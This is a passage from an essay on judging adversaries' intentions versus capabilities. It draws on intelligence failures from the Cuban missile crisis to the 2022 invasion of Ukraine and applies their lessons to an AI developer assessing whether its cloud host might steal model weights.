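NIST has no formula for the likelihood that an adversary will try, so the assessor has to judge it from the three ratings above it. NIST does supply tables for combining the two likelihoods, and then for combining the result with the impact. The intelligence service's risk comes out much higher than the host's, so the developer knows to start there. But the host is still on the list, with a moderate risk. Under Singer's formula, a score of zero for intent would have removed it.

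The host's result also depends on the rule for combining the likelihoods. NIST allows organizations to use other rules if they state them. One rule takes the lower of the two likelihoods, which would reduce the host's risk to low. Another, the capability approach, assumes that adversaries will attempt any attack that could do harm, and it gives the host the same very high risk as the intelligence service. A developer that publishes only the final rating therefore omits the assumption that most affects it.

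### From intent to incentive

Rating the host's intent as very low still requires a judgment about what its managers are thinking. Asking what they would gain or lose by stealing the model is more defensible. Cyber Prep, MITRE's method for describing cyber threats, defines intent as the outcomes an adversary seeks, the consequences it wants to avoid, and how strongly it feels about both. The first two are largely matters of incentive. The foreword to the essays by Kuznar and colleagues calls for psychology, neuroscience and anthropology, among other fields, to help measure intent, but a developer can start studying a host's incentives by reading the contract and the company's accounts.

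Jervis gives an example from the 1970s, when Ethiopia wanted guarantees that the Territory of Afars and Issas, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that the railroad between them was already the best possible guarantee, because the territory could not do without the revenue. This reassurance would last as long as the territory needed the money, regardless of who led it or whether they liked Ethiopia.

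An attacker may also get little use out of what it takes. Jervis points out that a state may leave a neighbor's land alone because the land has no raw materials or would cost too much to garrison. Aggression can damage the attacker's reputation for years. Bismarck's earlier wars made other powers reluctant to work with Germany after 1871, even when he wanted to keep the peace.

Strong business ties alone are not enough. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War, and Japan attacked it anyway. Dependence can also give one side leverage over the other. Charles de Gaulle won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union. A host that would lose money by stealing a model might still be able to demand more access to it as a condition of renewing the contract.

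A company's incentives also differ from those of its employees. A technician with large debts may gain from a theft that would ruin their employer. NIST lists individual insiders separately from partner organizations, and a developer should assess them separately too.

### When the prize grows

The obvious objection is that incentives also change. In the earlier example of a theft that would gain $1 billion and risk $20 billion, a 5 percent chance of detection cancels out the gain. If the model becomes worth $5 billion to the thief, the chance has to be at least 25 percent. If it becomes worth $25 billion, even certain detection does not cancel out the gain. The financial reason for trusting the host has then disappeared, even if its intentions stayed friendly throughout.

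The loss may grow along with the gain, because a more valuable model probably brings the host more business. If both rise fivefold, the required chance of detection stays the same. But the host has less to lose as the contract nears its end, while the weights may be just as valuable.

Weight theft also differs from the small, repeated dealings in which cooperation is easiest to maintain. Jervis suggests dividing a large transaction into smaller ones, so that neither side gains much by cheating once and each can stop if the other cheats. A thief who copies a complete set of weights gets everything at once. The developer can limit this somewhat by keeping its newest models off a host's machines, but the host would still have any models left there.

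Supporters of the incentive approach can reply that changes in incentives are usually easier to see than changes of mind. A developer can see when its host launches a competing model, gets a new owner or lets a contract run down, and it can decide in advance to do a new assessment after any of these events. NIST tells organizations to monitor adversaries' capabilities and intent, and warns that risk assessments are valid only for a limited time.

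The reply works only if the developer has time to act on what it sees, a condition the Australian planners also relied on in 1971. Suppose installing hardware that keeps the host from reading the weights would take two years, and the host can end the contract with six months' notice. A developer that waits for the notice will finish eighteen months after the contract ends. To finish in time, it would have to start while the host still had every reason to behave well.

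## When governments misjudged intentions

A defender who waits for signs of hostility trusts that the signs will come in time and that someone will read them correctly. Several governments have relied on a mistaken judgment of what an adversary wanted and discovered the mistake only after missiles or troops had arrived. Later inquiries had access to secret files, so these failures are unusually well documented. They are also a biased sample, because governments don't appoint commissions when analysts correctly predict that a neighbor will not attack. The cases can therefore show how judgments about intent go wrong, but not how often.

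### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, American analysts watched Soviet ships deliver large quantities of arms to Cuba. They knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles and would gain from placing some within easy reach of American cities. They said so on 19 September in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a special estimate known as SNIE 85-3-62, but thought the Soviets were unlikely to do it. They believed the buildup was mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack, which a missile base might provoke. They also considered such a base "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and thought even a submarine base more likely.

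On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites. The Soviets later said they had delivered 42 missiles, which fitted the American evidence, according to a memorandum in *The Aftermath*, a CIA collection of declassified documents.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). With no direct evidence of a decision to send missiles, the analysts had relied on precedent. They reasoned that Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how strongly Americans felt about Castro. Kent argued that the analysts had judged the American mood correctly and that the Soviets had misjudged it. The analysts missed the decision, he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

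The analysts had worked out Soviet incentives using American beliefs about the risk. Under the earlier rule, an attack is worthwhile when G > p × L, where p is now the chance of a strong American reaction. Suppose the missiles were worth 10 to the Soviets and they would lose 40 if the reaction was strong. An analyst who puts p at 80 percent expects a loss of 32 and rules the move out, but a Soviet leader who puts it at 20 percent expects a loss of 8 and sends the missiles. A developer can make the same error about its cloud company, because the company acts on its own estimate of the chance of getting caught, which may be lower than the developer's.

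President Kennedy's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was less forgiving than Kent. In February 1963 it blamed the mistaken estimate on poor intelligence coverage of Cuba, a firm belief that the Soviets would not take the risk, and an unimaginative reading of the available clues. It listed 35 examples of clues from May to October, but admitted that it was judging with hindsight. Kent thought that two or three of the eight reports listed by the CIA's inspector general should have given analysts pause, but that none of those had arrived by 19 September.

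The board also noticed that the analysts had warned officials, in the body of the estimate, to examine the possibility of missiles carefully even though it ran counter to Soviet policy at the time. The analysts left this warning out of their conclusions. A developer that trusts its host could easily lose a caveat in the same way between its internal assessment and its public commitment.

Meanwhile, the United States was not searching Cuba closely from the air. On 10 September the CIA proposed a single flight around and over the island. The secretary of state feared that losing a plane would weaken the American claim to fly over international waters, so the CIA split the flight into four missions. The agency also avoided flying over Cuba when more than a quarter of the sky was overcast, and the next successful mission came only on 26 September. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, part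 of the CIA director's correspondence that month, shows that officials already knew Soviet antiaircraft missiles might soon keep them from seeing later developments. The board did not say that the estimate had caused the delays, but officials who thought offensive missiles unlikely had little reason to hurry.

Kent rejected the obvious remedy of assuming the worst. He argued that if analysts predict everything an adversary is capable of doing, their readers will either stop listening or be frightened into a bad decision. That is a good argument against predicting the worst, but a weaker one against checking whether it is happening. The government could have sent another plane over western Cuba without predicting that the plane would find anything.

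### Egypt's missing aircraft

Israel's misreading of Egyptian intentions in 1973 began with a judgment about Egypt's capability. After Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in six days in 1967, its military intelligence adopted a theory known as "the Concept". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, the theory held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze its main airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. Some accounts add that Egypt was also waiting for missiles that could reach Israeli cities. Because Egypt lacked the aircraft that analysts thought it needed, they concluded that it did not intend to go to war.

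*Israel's Wars, 1947–1993* traces the Concept to documents that a close aide of the Egyptian president passed to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. If that is right, the Concept once reflected what Egypt's leaders thought they needed. The commission found that it was obsolete by October 1973.

The analysts were right that Egypt could not defeat Israel without better weapons and that Egypt's leaders knew it, but they wrongly inferred that Egypt would not attack. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, explains in Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure* that President Anwar Sadat had a more modest goal. Egypt and Syria would try to take back land they had lost in 1967 and then negotiate from a better position. Although Egypt could not paralyze the Israeli air force, it could send an army across the Suez Canal and protect its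 troops with antiaircraft missiles.

A capability is the ability to do a particular thing, and the analysts had assessed Egypt's ability to fight a different war from the one it planned. A developer could make a similar mistake about its host. It might conclude that the host has no use for a stolen model because the host could never sell one without attracting notice. But the host might only want to study the model to improve its own, which it could do in private.

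Egypt's preparations were visible. On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command gave documents describing them to a superior, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Analysts knew the forces along the front lines were larger than ever, but they thought the Egyptian forces were there for an exercise and the Syrian forces for defense. On 5 October they still called war a "low probability". Talking to Egyptian soldiers might not have helped. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that at least 93% of the officers did not know about the attack two days before it began.

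Israel's defense depended on calling up its reserves, which takes time. Eliyahu Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had promised enough warning for an orderly call-up, and the army based its plans on that promise. At about 4:30 a.m. on 6 October, Zeira reported that war would begin at 6 p.m. It began at about 2 p.m., so the army had about nine and a half hours' warning. It had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular troops alone.

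The Agranat Commission found that Zeira had had no grounds for such a promise. It recommended removing Zeira and the head of intelligence research, as well as the army's chief of staff, David Elazar. Its criticism of Elazar in effect applied the capability rule over a few days instead of decades. It held that he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to the enemy's, and a much larger one on 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

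The rule would have worked only if Israel had known how strong its enemies were. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan testified that intelligence had been misleading about both the balance of forces and the enemy's intentions, according to Israel National News. He had been fairly certain the army could hold off a first strike.

### Waiting for Argentina to decide

The Israelis missed an existing plan in 1973, but Argentina may not have had a firm plan for the British to miss in early 1982.

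Argentina had long claimed the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, and nobody seriously doubted that it could take them. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), usually called the Franks report, noted that Argentina had always had the capability for a sudden, successful attack. The islands were close to Argentina and far from Britain, which kept only a small detachment of marines there and, in summer, the ice-patrol ship HMS *Endurance*. British governments had been unwilling to station enough troops to repel an invasion and relied on diplomacy instead, so the islands' safety depended largely on what Argentina wanted.

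In July 1981 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, judged that Argentina would prefer to gain the Falkland Islands peacefully and would use force only as a last resort. It expected diplomatic and economic pressure to come first, such as cutting off the islands' air service and fuel. It also warned that if Argentina lost hope of a peaceful transfer, it might act swiftly and without warning, possibly with a full-scale invasion.

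British officials planned around the expected sequence and paid less attention to the warning. In January 1982 Argentina's new military government, under General Leopoldo Galtieri, demanded serious negotiations that would lead within a year to recognition of its sovereignty over the islands. On 1 March it publicly claimed the right to choose another procedure if the talks failed. British intelligence staff considered at least four times whether to update the July assessment, but they did not start work on a new one until March and never finished it. The British government had also announced that it would withdraw the *Endurance*. The Franks committee considered this decision inadvisable because the ship was a sign of Britain's commitment to the islands.

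Argentine troops landed on 2 April. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that nobody in London could have foreseen that they would land that day, because Argentina's rulers had probably not given the order until 31 March or 1 April. Omand makes the same point about autocrats who mass troops on a border, as Vladimir Putin did before invading Ukraine in 2022.

British ministers had two days' notice of the invasion. A nuclear-powered submarine needed about two weeks to reach the Falklands, and surface ships about three. The committee estimated that the last chance to send a force that would arrive in time was around 5 March, more than three weeks before Galtieri ordered the invasion. Even immediate knowledge of his order would have come too late.

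Sending ships earlier might have backfired. Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, feared that the news would leak and wreck the negotiations, which the committee considered a reasonable view. This is the danger Jervis described, that preparing for an adversary can provoke it. A submarine would have been easier to hide, and the previous government had secretly sent one in 1977 along with two frigates. The government sent a submarine on 29 March. The committee thought there was a case for sending it a few days earlier, though it still could not have arrived before the invasion.

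The Franks committee declined to blame the government for the invasion. James Callaghan, prime minister in 1977, complained that Franks had painted a splendid picture and then thrown a bucket of whitewash over it. The facts the committee gathered are more useful than its verdict. They show that an assessment can be reasonable at the time and include the right warning, yet still leave a territory undefended.

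Part of the trouble was that the Falklands were a low priority for British intelligence. Abdalla and Davies (2021), in *Intelligence, Policy, and the Mandate*, note that reviews of intelligence failures, from the Falklands to Iraq, have repeatedly found that the subject had been a low priority. If a government thinks a country is unlikely to attack, it assigns few people to watch it, and is then less likely to notice when the country changes its mind. The same could happen with a trusted host whose staff nobody monitors.

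### The plan Israel already had

Before Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel had obtained a copy of the plan. Hamas had begun discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, according to DW, and its leader Yahya Sinwar did most of the planning. Israeli officers called the plan "Jericho Wall". They knew about it for years but thought it unrealistic, as FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, reports in its summary of the Israeli army's inquiries.

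Israeli intelligence believed that the fighting of May 2021 had deterred Hamas from ground attacks and that Sinwar was a pragmatist who did not want a major escalation. The army thought Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting Israel, according to *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* (Goldenberg, 2025).

These beliefs affected how Israel used its troops. In July 2022 the head of the army's operations division ordered preparations for a war based on Jericho Wall, but nothing came of it, as Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The army trusted its new barrier around Gaza and stationed fewer soldiers along it. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks after the war began.

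On the night before the attack, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, noticed that Hamas was activating dozens of SIM cards. Michigan Public (2025) reported that agents dismissed this because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before. The service still warned other agencies of possible "offensive activity" at 3:03 a.m. and sent a small team south. Hamas attacked a few hours later and killed nearly 1,200 people.

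The agents treated the previous year's activity as a false alarm. But Zitun reports that Hamas had originally planned to attack during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022 and then postponed, so that activity may have been a sign of a real attack. British officials made a related mistake in 1982, when they took comfort from many earlier Argentine threats that had come to nothing. A year without an attack is good evidence of peaceful intent only if the adversary was not preparing to attack that year.

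The army published summaries of its own inquiries in February 2025. According to Zitun, it found that analysts had focused on Hamas's intentions instead of its capabilities. This finding strongly supports planning against capability, but the army had also underestimated Hamas's capabilities. Southern Command's worst case was an infiltration by about 70 attackers at two points, and around 5,000 came. Goldenberg reports that planners expected attacks from at most eight points on the border, while Hamas had more than 60 routes. A general who ignored intentions and prepared only for the official worst case would still have been overrun.

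The two errors were probably connected. Omand cites Israeli press reports that senior officers explained away the training and the captured plan as posturing, meant to keep up morale in Hamas and annoy Israel. Analysts who are sure that a group doesn't want a war will find it hard to take its war plans seriously. In 1973 analysts had made the reverse mistake, drawing conclusions about what Egypt wanted from what it could do.

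This exposes a weakness in Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent as though analysts could estimate each separately. Suppose both true scores are 8 out of 10, for a threat of 64. If one false belief leads analysts to rate both at 2, the result is 4. Multiplying the scores counts the same mistake twice, and the low result looks as if two separate judgments support it.

The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the Agranat Commission had already identified some of the same failings in the 1970s, including underestimating the enemy. The army's 2025 findings deserve somewhat less weight than the commission's because the army was investigating itself and did not examine the government's decisions.

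### Team B and the opposite mistake

People who study an adversary's aims closely can also overestimate the danger. In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush invited outside critics to challenge the agency's estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, using the same secret evidence. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, usually called Team B.

In its report *Soviet Strategic Objectives: An Alternative View*, Team B complained that CIA analysts paid close attention to Soviet weapons but neglected what Soviet leaders wanted them for. It said that when the analysts did consider aims, they assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans and would be satisfied with enough weapons to deter an attack. Team B believed the Soviets wanted superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

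The complaint had some merit. Kent's analysts had made a similar assumption in 1962, when they expected Soviet leaders to see the risks in Cuba as Americans did. But Team B's view of Soviet aims also influenced its estimates of Soviet weapons. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The political scientist Anne Hessing Cahn, in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), put the actual number at 235.

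Team B also looked for signs that the Soviets could track American submarines by some means other than sound. It found no such system in service but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. No evidence can count against analysts who reason this way, because they take the absence of a weapon as a sign that the enemy has hidden it.

Team B's interest in intentions may not have been the main problem. In 1978 a Senate committee criticized the panel for representing only one side of the debate about the Soviet Union. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own forecasts from 1974 to 1986 had also overstated the threat, predicting that the Soviets would modernize their nuclear forces faster than they did.

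### What leaders notice and what analysts count

Team B and the CIA had the same evidence but emphasized different parts of it. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo found a similar split between leaders and intelligence agencies in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). The book covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union as relations worsened in the late 1970s, and the Reagan administration's views as the Cold War ended.

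Yarhi-Milo used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine, for each period, what evidence people cited when they described the adversary's intentions and whether they changed their minds when that evidence changed. One chapter, *Theories of Intentions and the Problem of Attention*, sorts perceived intentions into five types, from accepting the status quo to unlimited expansion. It also sets out three established explanations, in which observers judge an adversary by its military capabilities, its military doctrine or its behavior.

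Yarhi-Milo's own explanation is "selective attention". Leaders are drawn to vivid information, especially impressions from personal meetings, and interpret it based on what they already believe. Intelligence agencies rely on what they have the staff and experience to measure, mostly the adversary's stock of weapons. Archival evidence strongly supported this explanation but gave only mixed support to the idea that everyone judges by capabilities or by behavior.

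After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote privately that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Jimmy Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 changed his opinion of the Soviets more than anything else they had done while he was in office. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over a series of summits, while American intelligence agencies, which were still tracking new Soviet weapons, changed their view more slowly.

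Leaders in the same government could also disagree about the same events. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was alarmed by Soviet involvement in the Horn of Africa in 1978, well before Carter's views hardened. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, did not see it as part of a larger Soviet plan.

The study explains how people form judgments about intent, but it doesn't show whose judgments are best. Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was disastrously wrong, while Reagan's of Gorbachev was largely right. The study also covers only three cases, two of them about the Soviet Union. Israeli intelligence before October 2023 doesn't fit the pattern well, since by the army's own account its analysts paid too little attention to capabilities.

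AI developers probably have a similar division of labor. The executives who negotiate with a cloud company get to know its managers and may become convinced that those managers would never steal a model. The security engineers may never meet the managers, but they can list which of the cloud company's employees have administrator rights. If only the executives decide whom the security commitment covers, they may give their impression of the managers more weight than the engineers' list.

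## When governments misjudged capabilities, and what the record shows

Engineers who list what a partner could do may get the list wrong too. American analysts spent much of the 1950s estimating how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would build, and twice predicted several times too many, even though these are physical objects that can eventually be counted.

### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched a display of Soviet air power and reported 28 Bisons, a new jet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that explains how analysts used the display to forecast Soviet bomber production. They measured the Bison factory's floor space on captured German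 photographs and assumed that it ran two shifts a day. They allowed for workers getting faster with practice and added a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build. They forecast that the Soviets would have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s.

The figure also matched what analysts believed about Soviet aims. American studies had found that an attack on US military bases, cities and industry would take roughly 500 bombers, and analysts assumed the Soviets wanted to be able to carry one out. Kaplan writes that the analysts accepted evidence that seemed to confirm this aim, whatever other evidence suggested.

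CIA economists then noticed that some tail numbers on photographed Bisons ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but none ended in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory made bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), officials estimated that 65 to 85 heavy bombers were in service, compared with about 220 forecast for the middle of that year. They also doubted the forecast of 800 by mid-1960. The Soviets never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers, according to Garthoff's history of the CIA's work, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

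### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American fears moved from bombers to missiles. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son compared two successive annual estimates of Soviet forces. The forecast of heavy bombers for 1960 had fallen from 400–600 to 100–200, but according to the newer estimate, the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in 1962. Kaplan thinks the Air Force had applied the old bomber number to missiles. Garthoff puts more weight on panic after Sputnik, a lack of information, and a habit of assuming the worst when in doubt.

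The forecasts for 1961 fell as the year approached:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers expected in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 (Air Force: at least 120; Army and Navy: "a few") |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later count for mid-1961 | 4 |

In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He said analysts had previously asked what the Soviets could build and now asked what they intended to build. Senators suspected a trick. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, insisted that the agency also had better evidence, including a Soviet test program that looked orderly and not rushed. The new approach moved the forecast in the right direction, but the figure for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high.

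The analysts' main difficulty was deciding what it meant that they had found so few launch sites. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Most of the group's colleagues thought this justified lowering the forecast, while the Air Force argued that the search had missed the missiles. Either could have been right, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In August 1960 the first successful spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 previous spy-plane flights. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported the following spring that Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were a bluff.

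The agencies revised their estimate on 21 September 1961. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) put the current force at 10 to 25 launchers and predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The Air Force dissented, claiming that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963. The later count for mid-1963 was 91.

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that the Air Force, which wanted money for its bombers and missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for that money, gave the lowest. Kaplan reports that few people at the CIA took the low estimates seriously, partly because of this competition, but those estimates were the closest to the truth. A developer should likewise be wary of a cloud company's flattering account of its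 own security, while recognizing that the account may be true even though the company has an interest in giving it.

The false alarm was expensive. Bird and Bird say that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. They also say that by 1961, and probably by 1959, there was a gap in America's favor. It is uncertain how much of the spending was due to the estimates, because Sputnik would have caused alarm anyway. The search for missiles also damaged diplomacy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, which was on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, and the United States stopped flying spy planes over the Soviet Union.

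Garthoff also describes a less visible harm of overestimating Soviet capabilities. Analysts believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, whereas an overestimate would only lead to unnecessary defense spending. They rarely considered that the Soviets might respond to an American buildup by building more weapons, in which case an overestimate would help create the threat it described.

### Then too few

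Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had warned in the 1950s that a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground, doubted that American forecasts generally exaggerated Soviet forces. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared the 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defense secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971 with the numbers the Soviets actually deployed. Most of the predictions gave a high and a low figure.

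The low figure never exceeded the true number. The midpoint exceeded it twice, and even the high figure reached it only nine times. On average, the midpoint for ICBMs was 67 percent of the true number. The predictions were further off for missiles that the Soviets had not yet begun to install when each prediction was made. The actual increase in those ICBMs averaged three times the predicted increase.

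The 51 predictions cover four kinds of weapon over one decade, so a single mistaken belief could have produced most of the errors. Wohlstetter was also arguing against people who blamed American exaggeration for the arms race. But the secret intelligence estimates were also too low. Garthoff reports that in 1964 the agencies expected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but the Soviets had 1,371. Even the Air Force had expected no more than 900.

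Wohlstetter and Garthoff both trace the low forecasts to a belief about intent. Analysts thought the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would be enough. Embarrassment over the missile gap probably contributed, since Wohlstetter observes that a publicly exposed error encourages a swing to the opposite extreme. The low forecasts led to renewed alarm in the 1970s, when Team B wrote its report.

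American analysts had underestimated some Soviet weapons even during the missile gap. In 1960 they thought the Soviets needed about 250 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe but not America. In September 1961 they raised this estimate to between 350 and 450, and the Soviets eventually had 709. Garthoff blames the analysts for judging Soviet priorities by their own. They called Europe and its surroundings "peripheral", although the American nuclear forces based there were close to the Soviet Union.

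Wohlstetter also questioned whether exaggerating a threat always speeds up an arms race, because a response may seem pointless if the threat looks large enough. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, used this argument against a large missile defense system. Similarly, if a developer's engineers assume that its host can defeat every safeguard, they may not bother with safeguards that would have stopped most of the host's technicians.

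### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, inspectors searched the country and found no stockpiles. They concluded that in 1991 Iraq had abandoned its nuclear program and destroyed its hidden chemical weapons.

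Analysts had good reason to suspect Saddam Hussein, who had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived United Nations inspectors. But they had little recent evidence. According to Grey Dynamics' *Intelligence Failure*, the United States had no human sources in Iraq between 1998, when the inspectors left, and 2003. It relied on satellite photographs and planned its intelligence gathering on the assumption that Saddam had the weapons.

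Analysts filled gaps in the evidence with their beliefs about Saddam's aims. The Silberman-Robb commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, examined Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets, and the commission agreed. An analyst already sure that Saddam wanted a bomb would naturally conclude that the tubes were for centrifuges, and then treat them as further evidence that he was building one.

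In its 2004 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee identified a related fault it called layering, in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose a conclusion needs three things to be true, and each is 80 percent likely if the ones before it are true. The conclusion is then only about 51 percent likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but an analyst who treats each step as settled will report it as nearly certain.

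The analysts were partly right about what Saddam wanted. The inspectors concluded that he hoped to resume some weapons programs once sanctions ended, and that he wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons. But the analysts wrongly inferred from those ambitions that he already had the weapons.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear program was far more advanced than intelligence agencies had expected. The Butler review, a British inquiry that reported in 2004, judged that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced some later assessments. Wohlstetter had described the same kind of overcorrection thirty years before.

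### Russia's army and Ukraine's

American and British intelligence correctly predicted Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Both governments took the unusual step of publishing secret intelligence about Russia's preparations and timetable. According to Omand in Engelsberg Ideas, French and German officials and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, did not fully accept the warnings.

That March, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the expense, but Vladimir Putin seems to have expected a much easier war. Grey Dynamics reports that senior officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, had told him to expect little resistance, and that he launched the invasion assuming Russian troops could encircle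 Kyiv in under three days. Omand suggests that the FSB may have failed to warn Putin about Ukrainian national feeling because it would have angered him. As in Cuba in 1962, analysts correctly judged that a move was unwise but wrongly concluded that the adversary would think so too.

American officials, by contrast, foresaw the 2022 invasion of Ukraine but expected it to go well for Russia. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces never took the city and had withdrawn from the area by early April.

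Part of this error was misjudging the Ukrainians' will to fight. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate in March that he had questioned it and that this had been a bad assessment. An invading army's capability depends partly on how hard the defenders resist, so counting its tanks is not enough to assess it.

### How one estimate leaks into the other

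Some of this mixing is unavoidable. Analysts can count the launchers another government has today without knowing its intentions. But the number it will have in five years depends on decisions it has not yet made, so a forecast of capability is partly a forecast of intent. When American analysts wrote about what the Soviets would "require", they were guessing at Soviet aims and expressing the guess as a number of missiles.

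Governments can also infer intent from capability, as Israel did in 1973 and France did in 2022. This is often reasonable, since people usually avoid doing things they expect to fail. But the French had a more realistic view of Russia's likely losses than Putin did, which made them less likely to predict the invasion. If the Americans had known how badly the Russian army would perform, they might also have doubted that Russia would invade.

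Analysts can check whether a capability estimate depends on assumptions about intent by changing the assumed intent and seeing whether the estimate changes. If they assumed the Soviets wanted only a deterrent, the 1957 forecast of 500 missiles would no longer hold, but the number of launchers in a satellite photograph would stay the same. A developer can apply the same test to its host. If its engineers report that "no technician can copy the weights" but would withdraw the statement on learning that one technician was a spy, they are relying on the technicians' honesty and have not established what the technicians can do.

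A host's future access is harder to estimate because it depends on the company's decisions, such as whether to move to new hardware or give its support staff new tools. An engineer's inspection is therefore good evidence of the host's access on that day, but the developer has to repeat it.

### Counting the quiet years

Like the misjudgments of intent, these cases are a biased sample because, as Abdalla and Davies note, failures get more intensive and more public scrutiny than successes. For example, Omand cites the head of MI5, who said that British agencies and police had foiled 31 late-stage terrorist plots in four years, and few people could name many of them.

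Some successful warnings look like mistakes. Suppose analysts warn of an invasion, the threatened country calls up its reserves, and no invasion follows. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the warning deterred the attacker or there was never going to be an attack.

A fairer test is to examine every judgment of a given kind, as Wohlstetter did. Garthoff lists errors in both directions even for the 1950s, when the agencies overestimated Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and fighter planes but underestimated medium bombers, uranium production and, early in the decade, the size of the army. This mix counts against any simple correction, such as halving every official estimate of an enemy's strength.

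No comparable survey covers judgments about intent, so the record can't establish which kind of estimate is more reliable overall. It does suggest that errors about existing capabilities are easier to correct. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, then largely disappeared within months once satellites could photograph the places where the missiles would have been. Analysts had no such way to check Khrushchev's plans for Cuba in 1962.

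### Missed attacks and false alarms

Agencies can miss fewer attacks by warning more often, but then they raise more false alarms. Garthoff mentions four occasions when American intelligence watched Soviet forces gather and could not say whether Moscow would use them. The Soviets invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, but did not invade Poland in 1980 or 1981. An analyst who predicted an invasion every time would have been wrong twice, as would one who never did.

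The better policy depends on the cost of each mistake. Imagine 100 such buildups, of which 10 lead to an attack:

| Policy | Attacks predicted | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn readily | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Warn reluctantly | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Warning readily catches four more attacks but raises 27 more false alarms. It is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about seven times (27 ÷ 4) as much harm as a false alarm. An inquiry into the five attacks missed under the second policy would probably recommend the first, because it wouldn't examine the false alarms the second had avoided.

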